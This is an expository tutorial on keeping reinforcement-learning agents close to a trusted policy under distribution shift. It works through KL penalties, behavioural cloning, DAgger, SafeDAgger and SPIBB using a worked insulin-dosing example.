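# Conservative policy improvement and safe imitation learning under distribution shift in reinforcement learning

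## The trusted policy and the kinds of shift

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings respond, and it receives a numerical score, called the reward, for how good the result was. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts how it acts to increase its total reward.

Reinforcement learning agents usually learn by trial and error, and in medicine or driving their mistakes can harm people. Conservative policy improvement and safe imitation learning both address this problem by starting from a trusted policy, a way of acting that people already accept as reasonably safe, and keeping the agent close to it. This is hard because of distribution shift, which means that the situations the agent meets once it is in charge differ from those its training covered.

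### A controller that doses insulin

This section defines its terms using a simple example with invented numbers, in which a controller recommends a small, medium or large dose of insulin at each meal to a person with diabetes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator for a fuller version of this task. Their agent receives glucose readings, the amount of insulin still active in the body and the history of meals, and recommends doses to simulated patients who don't always comply. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Lows are the more acute danger, so the scoring penalizes them more than highs.

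The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the current glucose level, the insulin still working and the meal on the table. The *action* is the dose. The *dynamics*, T(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities that taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′; here they depend on the patient's physiology. In this example, the reward is +1 for each later reading in range, −1 for each reading above 180 and −5 for each reading below 70. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one patient's day.

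What the agent tries to maximise, as Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the expected sum of rewards and not the next reward alone. Most methods also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which gives the *return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a patient is at 210 mg/dL before lunch. A medium dose leaves the next reading high and brings the following two into range, so the rewards are −1, 1, 1. A large dose brings the next reading into range, but sometimes the insulin keeps working for too long and the third reading falls below 70, so the rewards are 1, 1, −5. With γ = 0.9, the medium dose returns 0.71 and the large dose, when it ends in a low, returns −2.15. With γ = 0.5, the returns are −0.25 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking. If the discount factor is too low, the controller will accept a dangerous low this afternoon to avoid a mild high now.

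The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. It satisfies a recursion:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value, under π, of the next state)

The dynamics enter through that last term. Suppose that among the patients in the clinic's records, a large dose at 210 leads to a low one time in ten (a return of −2.15) and otherwise keeps all three readings in range (a return of 2.71). Its action value is then 0.9 × 2.71 + 0.1 × (−2.15), or about 2.22, well above the medium dose's 0.71.

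The trusted policy in this example is the clinician's dosing rule. At 210 mg/dL, it nearly always gives the medium dose and gives the large one about 1% of the time. The clinician rarely gives the large dose because some patients are far more sensitive to insulin than the ones this clinic has seen. The records don't contain this reason, and by the arithmetic above the rule looks wasteful.

### Shift that the agent causes and shift that it doesn't

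In *offline reinforcement learning*, the controller learns from the clinic's records alone, without treating anybody. This may be the only option in health care, because a half-trained policy could harm patients. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the purpose is to do something different from what the data show. A controller that only copied the clinicians could not improve on them.

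In *policy-induced shift*, the patients' bodies work exactly as before, but the agent meets new states because it acts differently from whoever produced the data. If the controller gives large doses more often, its patients will more often be at 85 mg/dL in mid-afternoon with a lot of insulin still active. The clinicians hardly ever let that happen, so the records contain few examples of how to treat it. Errors can also compound, since one misjudged dose leads to a state in which another misjudgement is more likely. Levine and colleagues note that limiting how far the learned policy departs from the policy behind the data also limits how far the visited states can drift, which is the basic argument for staying close to that policy.

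*Environment shift* is a change in the world itself. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, the way states produce observations, the way hardware and software carry out the policy, the dynamics and the reward. It counts only a change in one of these parts as a distributional shift. A gap between a dataset and a newly learned policy doesn't count, however large it is, because nothing that generates the data has changed. Much of the literature uses "distributional shift" for both, so a method built for policy-induced shift can gain a reputation for handling environment shift.

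Environment shift reaches the dosing controller in three ways.

The dynamics can change. For example, a patient the controller has treated for months may catch an infection that makes insulin less effective. The same dose at the same glucose level then leads to a different next glucose level.

The *context* can also be new. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "context" for a feature that stays fixed throughout an episode but may differ between episodes. In health care, one of its examples, the context is the patient. For a patient twice as sensitive as any in the records, the medium dose keeps all three readings in range and has a value of 2.71, while the large dose ends in a low half the time and has a value of 0.28. The controller wrongly ranks the large dose above the medium one for this patient.

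Whether a new patient counts as a change in dynamics depends on what the state includes. Kirk and colleagues include the context in the state, so the same dynamics apply to every patient, and a new patient is an unfamiliar region of the state space. But in the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, the agent can't observe the insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance that distinguish patients, so to the agent a new patient looks just like a change in the dynamics.

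Last, a cue can stop tracking the goal. In the clinic's records, dinner is always the biggest meal, so the hour of the day predicts the carbohydrates. A controller might learn to give a large dose in the evening and score very well. Then it is used for a night-shift nurse who eats her main meal at six in the morning and a snack at eight in the evening. Her physiology is ordinary and the reward hasn't changed, but the controller gives her a large evening dose for a dinner she isn't eating. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied failures of this type, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents ran competently past the coin they were meant to collect. Such a failure requires a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not later. The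 researchers expect agents to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, and the time of day is easier to measure than the carbohydrates in a meal.

A miscalibrated glucose sensor is also an environment shift, because a reading of 110 no longer corresponds to the same glucose level. Such shifts can be very hard to notice. In a small example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored, so the picture still shows "left" 70% of the time. The images don't reveal the change until the agent moves and the view shifts in the wrong direction.

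### Two ways of staying close

One way is to improve on the trusted policy only where the evidence supports it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each state of the dataset. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the trusted policy's probability for that action. It can choose among the other actions by their estimated values. If the records at 210 mg/dL contain 400 medium doses, 60 small ones and 3 large ones, the controller may choose between small and medium. It still gives the large dose one time in a hundred, as the trusted policy does, even if those 3 cases happened to go well.

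Conservative policy improvement needs a fixed dataset that includes rewards, and access to the actual action probabilities of the trusted policy, which Laroche and colleagues call the baseline. It requires no new interaction with patients. People must also believe in the reward, because "no worse than the clinician" means no worse as measured by that reward.

The other way is to imitate the trusted policy and then penalise departures from the imitation while training on a reward. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who doubts the reward. Suppose the clinic scores its controller only on readings above 180, because patients complain about those. That is a *proxy reward*, close to what the designers want in ordinary cases but terrible at the extreme, since the surest way to avoid high readings is to give every patient too much insulin.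 A penalty for departing from the clinician's habits should keep the controller from doing this.

The imitation step requires only recorded states and actions, without rewards or a written version of the clinician's rule. The later training needs a reward, even a flawed one, and something to train on, such as a simulator. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the trusted policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it is good in every respect. A clinician whose patients have slightly high readings all year could qualify, provided that none of them ever becomes unconscious.

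If the reward is wrong, selective improvement will optimize the wrong objective wherever data are plentiful, while an imitation penalty still pulls the policy toward the clinician's behavior. But the penalty does not guarantee that the resulting policy will outperform the clinician on any measure.

### KL divergence and why its direction matters

Penalising departure requires a measure of it. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

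KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(P ‖ Q) as the evidence for P that an observer should expect to collect if P is choosing the actions and the observer is unsure whether it's P or Q.

Drop the small dose, so that only two actions remain. The trusted policy gives the medium dose with probability 0.99 and the large dose with probability 0.01. A proposed policy gives each half the time. Then

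KL(proposed ‖ trusted) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(trusted ‖ proposed) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

These are the same two policies, and the answers differ by a factor of two and a half. The gap becomes much wider as the trusted policy gets more reluctant to give the large dose, with the proposed policy still at half and half:

| Trusted probability of a large dose | KL(proposed ‖ trusted) | KL(trusted ‖ proposed) |
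| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(proposed ‖ trusted) grows without limit as the clinician's probability of an action the proposed policy takes approaches zero, while KL(trusted ‖ proposed) barely changes. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard the first as the safety-conscious direction. They also prefer it to measures that only subtract one probability from another, because the difference in the probability of a large dose rises only from 0.49 to 0.50 between the first row and the last.

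The cautious penalty stops the controller from adding behaviour but penalizes it only mildly for losing behaviour. If the clinician splits evenly between small and medium doses and the controller always gives medium, KL(proposed ‖ trusted) is only 0.69, while the other direction is infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in language models, where the reference policy is an earlier version of the model. It calls KL(reference ‖ policy) the forward direction and KL(policy ‖ reference) the reverse. Either can serve as the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives both objectives, each an expected reward minus β times the divergence, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference.

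Imitation and the penalty tend to use opposite directions of KL divergence. Supervised imitation minimises the forward divergence, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so at best it makes KL(trusted ‖ imitation) small. The penalty then controls KL(proposed ‖ imitation). Because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, KL(proposed ‖ trusted) can be large even when both are small, as Cohen and colleagues show. Suppose the clinician never gives the large dose in some state and the imitation gives it 1% of the time. The imitation is only 0.01 nats off, and a controller that copies it exactly incurs no penalty, but the controller's divergence from the clinician is infinite.

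### Relative to which environment does the guarantee hold?

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ

where ρ is expected return, π the new policy, π_b the trusted one, ζ an allowance for error, and M\* the true environment that produced the data. M\* stands on both sides. For the clinic's own kind of patient, switching from the medium dose to the large one gains about 1.5 at 210 mg/dL. For the insulin-sensitive newcomer the same switch loses about 2.4, and the theorem isn't violated, because he isn't in M\*. Nor would more data of the same kind help. A million further records from the same clinic would support the large dose ever more firmly and leave him just as badly off.

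A KL limit gives a different type of guarantee. Cohen and colleagues define theirs as a maximum over everything the agent might observe, so it holds in any environment, but it guarantees only that the controller will resemble the reference policy. That is valuable if the clinician's rule is sound for the new patient, but if the rule was written for adults and the patient is a child, the controller will resemble a bad rule. If the reference is an imitation of the clinician, then in states the clinician never faced, the controller is compared with a prediction of what the clinician would have done.

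There is evidence that the environment a guarantee assumes matters. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Policies that met the limits on the training patients frequently broke them on unseen patients, across diabetes types and age groups. The patients were simulated, but hidden differences between real patients are unlikely to be smaller. Wibowo and colleagues find that the ranking of methods depends on which part of the environment changes, and that none of the studies they mapped had tested a change in how observations arise. A dosing controller with published evidence of robustness to distribution shift may therefore never have been tested with a faulty glucose sensor.

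## Imitating the trusted policy

A KL penalty requires a reference policy that a computer can evaluate, and imitation learning builds one from records of the clinician's doses. Papers on imitation learning call the trusted policy the *expert*.

### Behavioural cloning

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The clinic collects episodes in which the clinician chooses the doses, then reduces each episode to pairs of the state at a meal and the dose she gave.

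Next, the clinic trains a model to predict the dose from the state by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The simplest loss counts the meals at which the model's dose differs from hers. For doses measured in units, the squared difference is common. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the dose she chose. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so a model that nearly rules out a dose she chose gets a large loss.

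Finally, the clinic measures the model's error on patients it set aside before training. It should set aside whole patients rather than scattered meals, because one person's meals resemble each other. A model trained on a patient's Monday and Wednesday dinners will look more accurate on Tuesday's than it would on a new patient's.

Suppose the dose chosen by the model, now called the *clone*, differs from the clinician's at one held-out meal in a thousand. This low error rate was measured only in states that the clinician's own dosing leads to, because she dosed the held-out patients too.

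### How a small error grows

In this example, an episode is 100 meals, about a month. Each meal has a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the next reading is out of range. T is the number of steps, and ε is the clone's error rate per step on the expert's states. We assume the clinician always gives the same dose in the same state.

Until its first mistake, the clone has made exactly the choices she would have made, so it is still among the states for which ε was measured. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in the episode is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the patient may be in a state that appears nowhere in the records, and there the error rate could be anything. At worst the clone gets every remaining meal wrong, at a cost of at most T. Multiplying the two, with J for expected total cost:

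J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.1 and the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. Over 200 meals, the bound on the extra cost is 40.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start from this bound, which two of them had published earlier, and point out that mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems. In one example, a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. With the same ε and T, their formula for this case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, roughly half the bound. The bound is higher because the derivation above counts all 100 steps after any mistake, whereas a mistake at step 60 can cause errors only in the last 40.

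### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

The obvious repair is to get the expert's answers in the states where the clone ends up. Ross and his co-authors called their procedure DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert acts, and a first clone learns from the records.
2. The clone acts for a batch of episodes and visits whatever states its choices lead to.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action she would have taken.
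4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new clone learns from the whole pile.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the clone that does best on validation is the result.

In step 2, the expert can optionally take some of the actions, with a probability that falls from round to round. This keeps the early clones, which are poor, from filling the dataset with states that a better clone would never reach.

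The improved bound uses a different ε, the error rate on the clone's *own* states. Imagine a series of hybrids in which the clone doses the first t meals and the clinician doses the rest. At t = 0 the hybrid is just the clinician, and at t = 100 it is just the clone. Going from one hybrid to the next changes who doses a single meal, and she handles everything after it. Let u be the most that one wrong dose can add to the total cost when she takes over straight afterwards. Each change then adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that meal, and adding up all T changes gives

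J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ uTε

With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

The bound depends on u. If a wrong dose spoils one reading and the clinician then corrects the problem, u is about 1. If it puts the patient in hospital for the rest of the month, u is close to 100 and the bound is back at 10. DAgger helps when the expert can recover from the clone's mistakes.

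The two figures of 0.001 also refer to different errors. The clinic can measure the error on the clinician's states with held-out data. DAgger can achieve 0.001 on the clone's own states only if a single model is that accurate on the data from all rounds combined. Even then, the guarantee includes an extra term. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that term is a constant that could easily be larger than 0.1, though further rounds shrink it.

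Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a person providing the steering. A clone trained only on the person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because most were alike and didn't teach it to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its clone never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A clone trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle, a position it had no examples of.

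Both bounds compare the learned policy with the expert in the same environment. If the track turns icy after training, DAgger's dataset still contains the expert's action labels for a dry track.

### What the expert's help costs

DAgger takes a lot of expert time because someone must label every state the clone visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that the labeling is exhausting and that people do it badly. Drivers whose steering has no effect on the car get no feedback, and people don't steer well without it.

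It is also risky, because the clone chooses the actions while it still performs poorly. A half-trained insulin controller would be dosing patients while the clinician recorded the doses she would have given. The clinic could use simulated patients, but her labels would then be doses for the simulator's physiology.

Zhang and Cho's answer is SafeDAgger, which adds a second model called the *safety policy*. From the camera image alone, and without consulting the expert, it predicts whether the clone's steering is about to differ too much from the expert's. The rule for taking over is

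expert drives if (clone's steering − expert's steering)² > τ, otherwise the clone drives

where the safety policy supplies a prediction of whether the left side exceeds τ. They set τ = 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and about 78% of the initial training examples counted as safe. In each round the car drives under this rule, the expert labels only the flagged states, and both models train again on the enlarged data.

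| Method | Who acts while data accumulate | What the expert labels | Risk during collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | The expert | Nothing beyond her own recorded actions | No more than usual |
| DAgger | Mostly the clone | Every state visited | The clone's early mistakes happen for real |
| SafeDAgger | The clone, or the expert when the safety policy flags a state | Flagged states only | Mistakes that the safety policy misses |

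The SafeDAgger experiments used a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three others for testing. A clone trained only on the expert's driving could not drive well alone. When the safety policy switched control between the clone and the expert, the car drove perfectly, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the clone drove perfectly by itself. Plain DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training examples, so the gain probably came from which states SafeDAgger kept.

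The expert here was a program with access to the true positions of the other cars, so the study didn't test how a tired human would do in that role. The rule compares steering but not braking, so a clone heading straight for a stationary car counts as safe if its steering matches the expert's. The safety policy takes the clone's internal features as input, so it can't use any information those features leave out. SafeDAgger measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger. A separate theory addresses when an agent should ask for help.

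### When plain cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that a policy cloned from recorded demonstrations alone can often do as well, which would make all this effort unnecessary in those cases.

The clone incurs extra cost only in episodes where it departs from the expert, so if p is the chance that it departs anywhere in an episode, the extra cost is at most Tp. The derivation of the quadratic bound replaced p with its upper limit, Tε, which can be far too high. An error rate of 0.001 per meal could mean that one patient in ten gets one wrong dose in the month, in which case p = 0.1 and the bound is 10. It could also mean that one patient in a thousand gets wrong doses all month, in which case p = 0.001 and the bound is 0.1, without any interactive labelling. A clinic can check which case it is in by counting the held-out episodes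 with at least one disagreement, as well as the meals with disagreements.

Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss controls the clone's behaviour over whole episodes. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the extra cost is of the order of

T × ln|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the training chooses among. The older analysis has T² in place of T. For 100-step episodes, that is about a hundred times fewer demonstrations for the same accuracy, constants aside. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no interactive method can do better in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, rescaled for episode length, did not grow as episodes got longer.

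This result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates and one policy to serve for every step. If each step has its own separate policy to learn, the T² comes back. It can also come back when the expert's choices are random, unless something like the ability to recover from mistakes limits the damage. Randomness is a problem for the clinic because a clinician who reacts to something the records leave out, such as how pale the patient looks, gives different doses in what appear to be identical states, so her choices look random in the clone's training data.

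The paper does not deny that cloning has problems in practice. It suggests that interaction may help for reasons the usual theory misses, such as exploration.

### Cues that merely went along with the action

A clone can have a very low error rate per step and still fail in every episode. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a clone that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A clone trained on the same images with the dashboard masked drives properly.

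Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 frames, the driver stops once, and the brake light follows the pedal by one frame. A cloned policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in every frame except the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its error rate is 0.002. But when the policy drives, the light starts off and only braking turns it on, so the policy never brakes and fails on every drive that requires stopping for a pedestrian.

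This is *causal confusion*: the clone relies on something that accompanied the right action without causing it. One symptom is that the clone gets worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which one clone saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The clone with the history predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

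Past actions are the usual cause of this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this form of it the copycat problem. For example, clinicians mostly repeat the previous dose, so a clone that always repeats it will look accurate on held-out patients but never react to an infection.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of its inputs, with the rest blanked out, and then searching for the right subset. They either ask the expert about the states where the policies for different subsets disagree most, or run those policies and compare their total rewards. On two simple control tasks, the trial runs took tens of episodes. DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to match the performance their method reached with far fewer. On Atari games only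 the trial runs worked, and these require a reward signal and a setting where failure does no harm.

Later methods use evidence that is easier to collect. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of the demonstrations to find which inputs to mask, without querying the expert again. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking.

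The brake light misleads the clone because the clone has taken over the driving, which is a policy-induced shift. DAgger eventually exposes the mistake, since the expert keeps labelling the unlit frames "brake". A cue can also fail because the world has changed, as the hour of the day did for the night-shift nurse. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and in every demonstration the cup stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl and still pick up the cup every time in training. No held-out check on those recordings will reveal the mistake, whatever the error metric. DAgger won't reveal it in that kitchen either, because the mistake only shows when somebody moves the bowl.

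### Copying the expert's corrections, and allowing for disturbances

Counting the clone's mistakes works when actions are discrete, such as a choice among three doses. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a dose in units, the clone is always slightly off, so its performance depends on whether these small errors shrink or build up over time.

Suppose the clinician gives 4 units at a glucose of 110 and would give 5 at 160, but nearly all the recorded meals are at 110. A clone that always gives 4 units has almost no loss, even though it hasn't learned to raise the dose with glucose as she does, by 0.02 units per mg/dL. Taylor Series Imitation Learning, or TaSIL, adds the mismatch in slopes to the loss, and the mismatch in higher derivatives if needed. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures success by the *imitation gap*, the largest distance between the clone's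 path and the expert's from the same starting point.

Their argument treats the clone as the expert plus a small disturbance to each action. They assume that the expert is stable, meaning that if disturbances to her actions are never larger than x, her path shifts by at most γ(x), a function that goes to zero with x. The gap is then at most γ of the largest difference in action *on the clone's path*. Training measures differences only on the expert's path, and a Taylor expansion connects the two:

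difference on clone's path ≤ difference on expert's path + (difference in slopes) × gap + smaller terms

The gap between the imitator's path and the expert's appears on both sides of the bound, so a large gap can sustain itself. If γ shrinks faster than its argument, for example γ(x) = x², an action error of 0.01 moves the path by only 0.0001, and plain cloning is enough. Less robust experts are harder to copy because the imitator must also match the slopes of their policies.

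The learner needs the derivatives of the expert's actions with respect to the state. A controller that is a program can compute them, or the learner can estimate them by asking the expert how it would act in neighbouring states and taking differences. A clinician would have to answer many hypothetical questions, but no patient would be treated according to the answers.

TaSIL by itself deals with policy-induced shift. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) combines it with an adaptive controller that handles disturbances in the environment. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) use the same combination but also train the clone differently.

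During flight, the adaptive controller compares the measured state with the one predicted by a model of the undisturbed drone, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. It smooths this estimate and subtracts it from the clone's command. Under certain assumptions about the dynamics, the distribution of the disturbed drone's states then stays within a distance ρ of the undisturbed drone's. This is the *2-Wasserstein distance*, roughly the root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

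Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use this distance in training. The clone has to match the expert at each demonstrated state and on the worst distribution of states within ρ of it. The expert's actions at those neighbouring states weren't recorded, so they extrapolate from her recorded action and slope. A second loss term penalises the clone if its next state could cross a safety boundary that has been moved inwards by a margin proportional to ρ. With two boundaries and a tolerated risk of 10%, for instance, the margin is about 4.5ρ. The clone should therefore depart from the expert's route where it runs too close to a boundary.

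The experiment used a simulated drone that learned to copy a planner flying circles of radius 0.8, with positions beyond 0.8 in two directions marked unsafe. The clone learned from 10 demonstrations of 150 points each. Without disturbances, standard TaSIL followed the circle. With randomly generated disturbances it strayed, and adding the adaptive controller brought it closer again. In all three cases the drone entered the unsafe region. The full method kept it out by cutting inside the circle near the boundaries and following the circle elsewhere.

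These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited to plotted flights, with no violation rates and no comparison with plain cloning or DAgger. More seriously, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the radius ρ empirically. The provable radius depends on the clone, which depends on the radius used to train it, and they leave this circularity for future work. The safety term covers only one step ahead from the expert's own states, and because it is a penalty, training can trade it off against imitation.

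The assumptions also limit which environment shifts it covers. The known part of the dynamics is linear, and the unknown part must act through the same channels as the controls, so that some command can cancel it. A gust that pushes the drone in a way its own motors could meets this condition. An infection that weakens insulin's effect roughly meets it too, since a larger dose offsets the change. A change that strengthens insulin's effect does not, because injected insulin can't be removed. A miscalibrated glucose sensor is worse, because the adaptive controller would treat the sensor's error as a disturbance and push the patient's real glucose off target to cancel it.

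## Improving on fixed data without falling below the trusted policy

If the clinic's records include rewards as well as doses, a learner can look for changes to the clinician's policy that would have given better results, rather than only cloning it. But any assurance that the new policy is no worse than hers must come from the same records.

### Stating the problem

*Safe policy improvement* is the task of using a fixed dataset to find a policy whose expected return in M\* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ below the trusted policy's. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most one dataset in twenty should lead to a policy more than 0.1 worse than the clinician's. Returning the clinician's own policy always meets this condition, even with ζ = δ = 0, so a useful method must also find improvements when the data support them.

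The obvious approach, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, builds an estimated environment M̂ from the records and finds the best policy in it. For each state and action, M̂ sets the probability of each next state to the fraction of recorded visits that led there, and the reward to the recorded average. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favors overestimates, and an estimate based on three records is much more likely to be far too high than one based on three hundred.

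A more careful learner could consider every environment that is plausible given the data and maximise its worst-case gain over the clinician. Laroche et al. report that Petrik et al. proved this problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. Practical methods either test a finished policy before use or limit what the learner may change.

### Testing a candidate before adopting it

Thomas and his co-authors took the testing approach in 2015 and called it *high-confidence policy improvement*. The clinic splits its records in two and learns a candidate policy from one part. It uses the other part to estimate the candidate's performance and compute a lower bound that the true performance should exceed with high probability. If the bound is above the clinician's performance, the clinic adopts the candidate. Otherwise, the method returns "no solution found", and the clinician carries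 on as before.

The estimate has to come from episodes in which the clinician chose the doses. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each episode by the probability of its doses under the candidate divided by their probability under the clinician. If the candidate gives a large dose 50% of the time in a situation where the clinician gives it 5% of the time, a large dose there multiplies the episode's weight by ten.

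Suppose the clinician's average return is 1.225, and 100 held-out episodes give the candidate a weighted average of 1.35 with a standard deviation of 2. A 95% lower bound from Student's t-test is

1.35 − 1.66 × 2/√100 ≈ 1.02

The bound is below 1.225, so the test returns no solution, although the candidate looks better on average. With 1,000 episodes and the same average, the bound rises to about 1.246 and the candidate passes.

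The method doesn't need a model of the environment, but the weights multiply along an episode. Three such large doses give a weight of 1,000, and one episode like that can dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In their own comparison, they had to lower the confidence level to 10% to get the best compromise between average performance and safety, and passing the test at that level means very little.

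### Copying the clinician where records are scarce

The method of Laroche and colleagues, *SPIBB* (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), limits the changes instead. In full, it works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state of the dataset.
2. Choose a threshold m. Every state–action pair with fewer than m visits is *rare*.
3. Build the estimated environment M̂ from the records.
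4. Start from the trusted policy and compute the value of every action in M̂.
5. In each state, copy the trusted policy's probability for every rare action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
6. Recompute the values for the new policy, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the policy stops changing.

If every action in a state is rare, the policy there is simply the clinician's.

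For one state, suppose the clinician gives small, medium and large doses with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The records contain 140, 50 and 10 visits, with estimated values of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, and the threshold is 30. Only the large dose is rare, so it keeps its probability of 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to the medium dose. The estimated value rises from

0.70 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.225

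to

0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.575

Basic RL would always give the large dose, with an estimated value of 3.0 based on ten visits. Suppose the large dose actually returns 3.0 80% of the time and −8 the other 20%, when it causes a severe low. Its true value is then 0.8, but ten visits will contain no severe low about 11% of the time. In those cases, Basic RL's policy has a true value of 0.8, compared with 1.115 for the clinician's rule and 1.465 for SPIBB's policy.

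SPIBB's true gain over the clinician is 0.35, the same as its estimated gain. The estimate for the large dose was badly wrong, but both policies give that dose equally often, so the error cancels.

A variant of SPIBB treats the clinician's probability for a rare action as a maximum, so the learner may lower it but not raise it. In the example so far this changes nothing, because the learner wants as many large doses as it can have. The variants differ if the ten large doses went badly and their estimated value is −1.0:

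| Policy | Small / medium / large, large dose estimated at 3.0 | Estimated value | Small / medium / large, large dose estimated at −1.0 | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 1.225 | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 1.025 |
| Basic RL | 0 / 0 / 1 | 3.0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.5 |
| SPIBB | 0 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.575 | 0 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.375 |
| SPIBB with a cap | 0 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.575 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.5 |

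Laroche and colleagues prove safety only for the version that copies the trusted policy's probabilities exactly. Most clinicians would probably prefer the capped version, since it doesn't have to keep giving a dose as often after bad results. But ten bad results can be bad luck, and once the learner can act on them, its estimation errors no longer cancel when its policy is compared with the trusted one.

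### The theorem and the numbers it needs

For that version, they prove that the safe improvement condition holds with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/m) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest size a return can have. The square-root part is the sampling error, which shrinks as the threshold m rises. The bracket at the end is the estimated gain. If the gain is larger than the sampling error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

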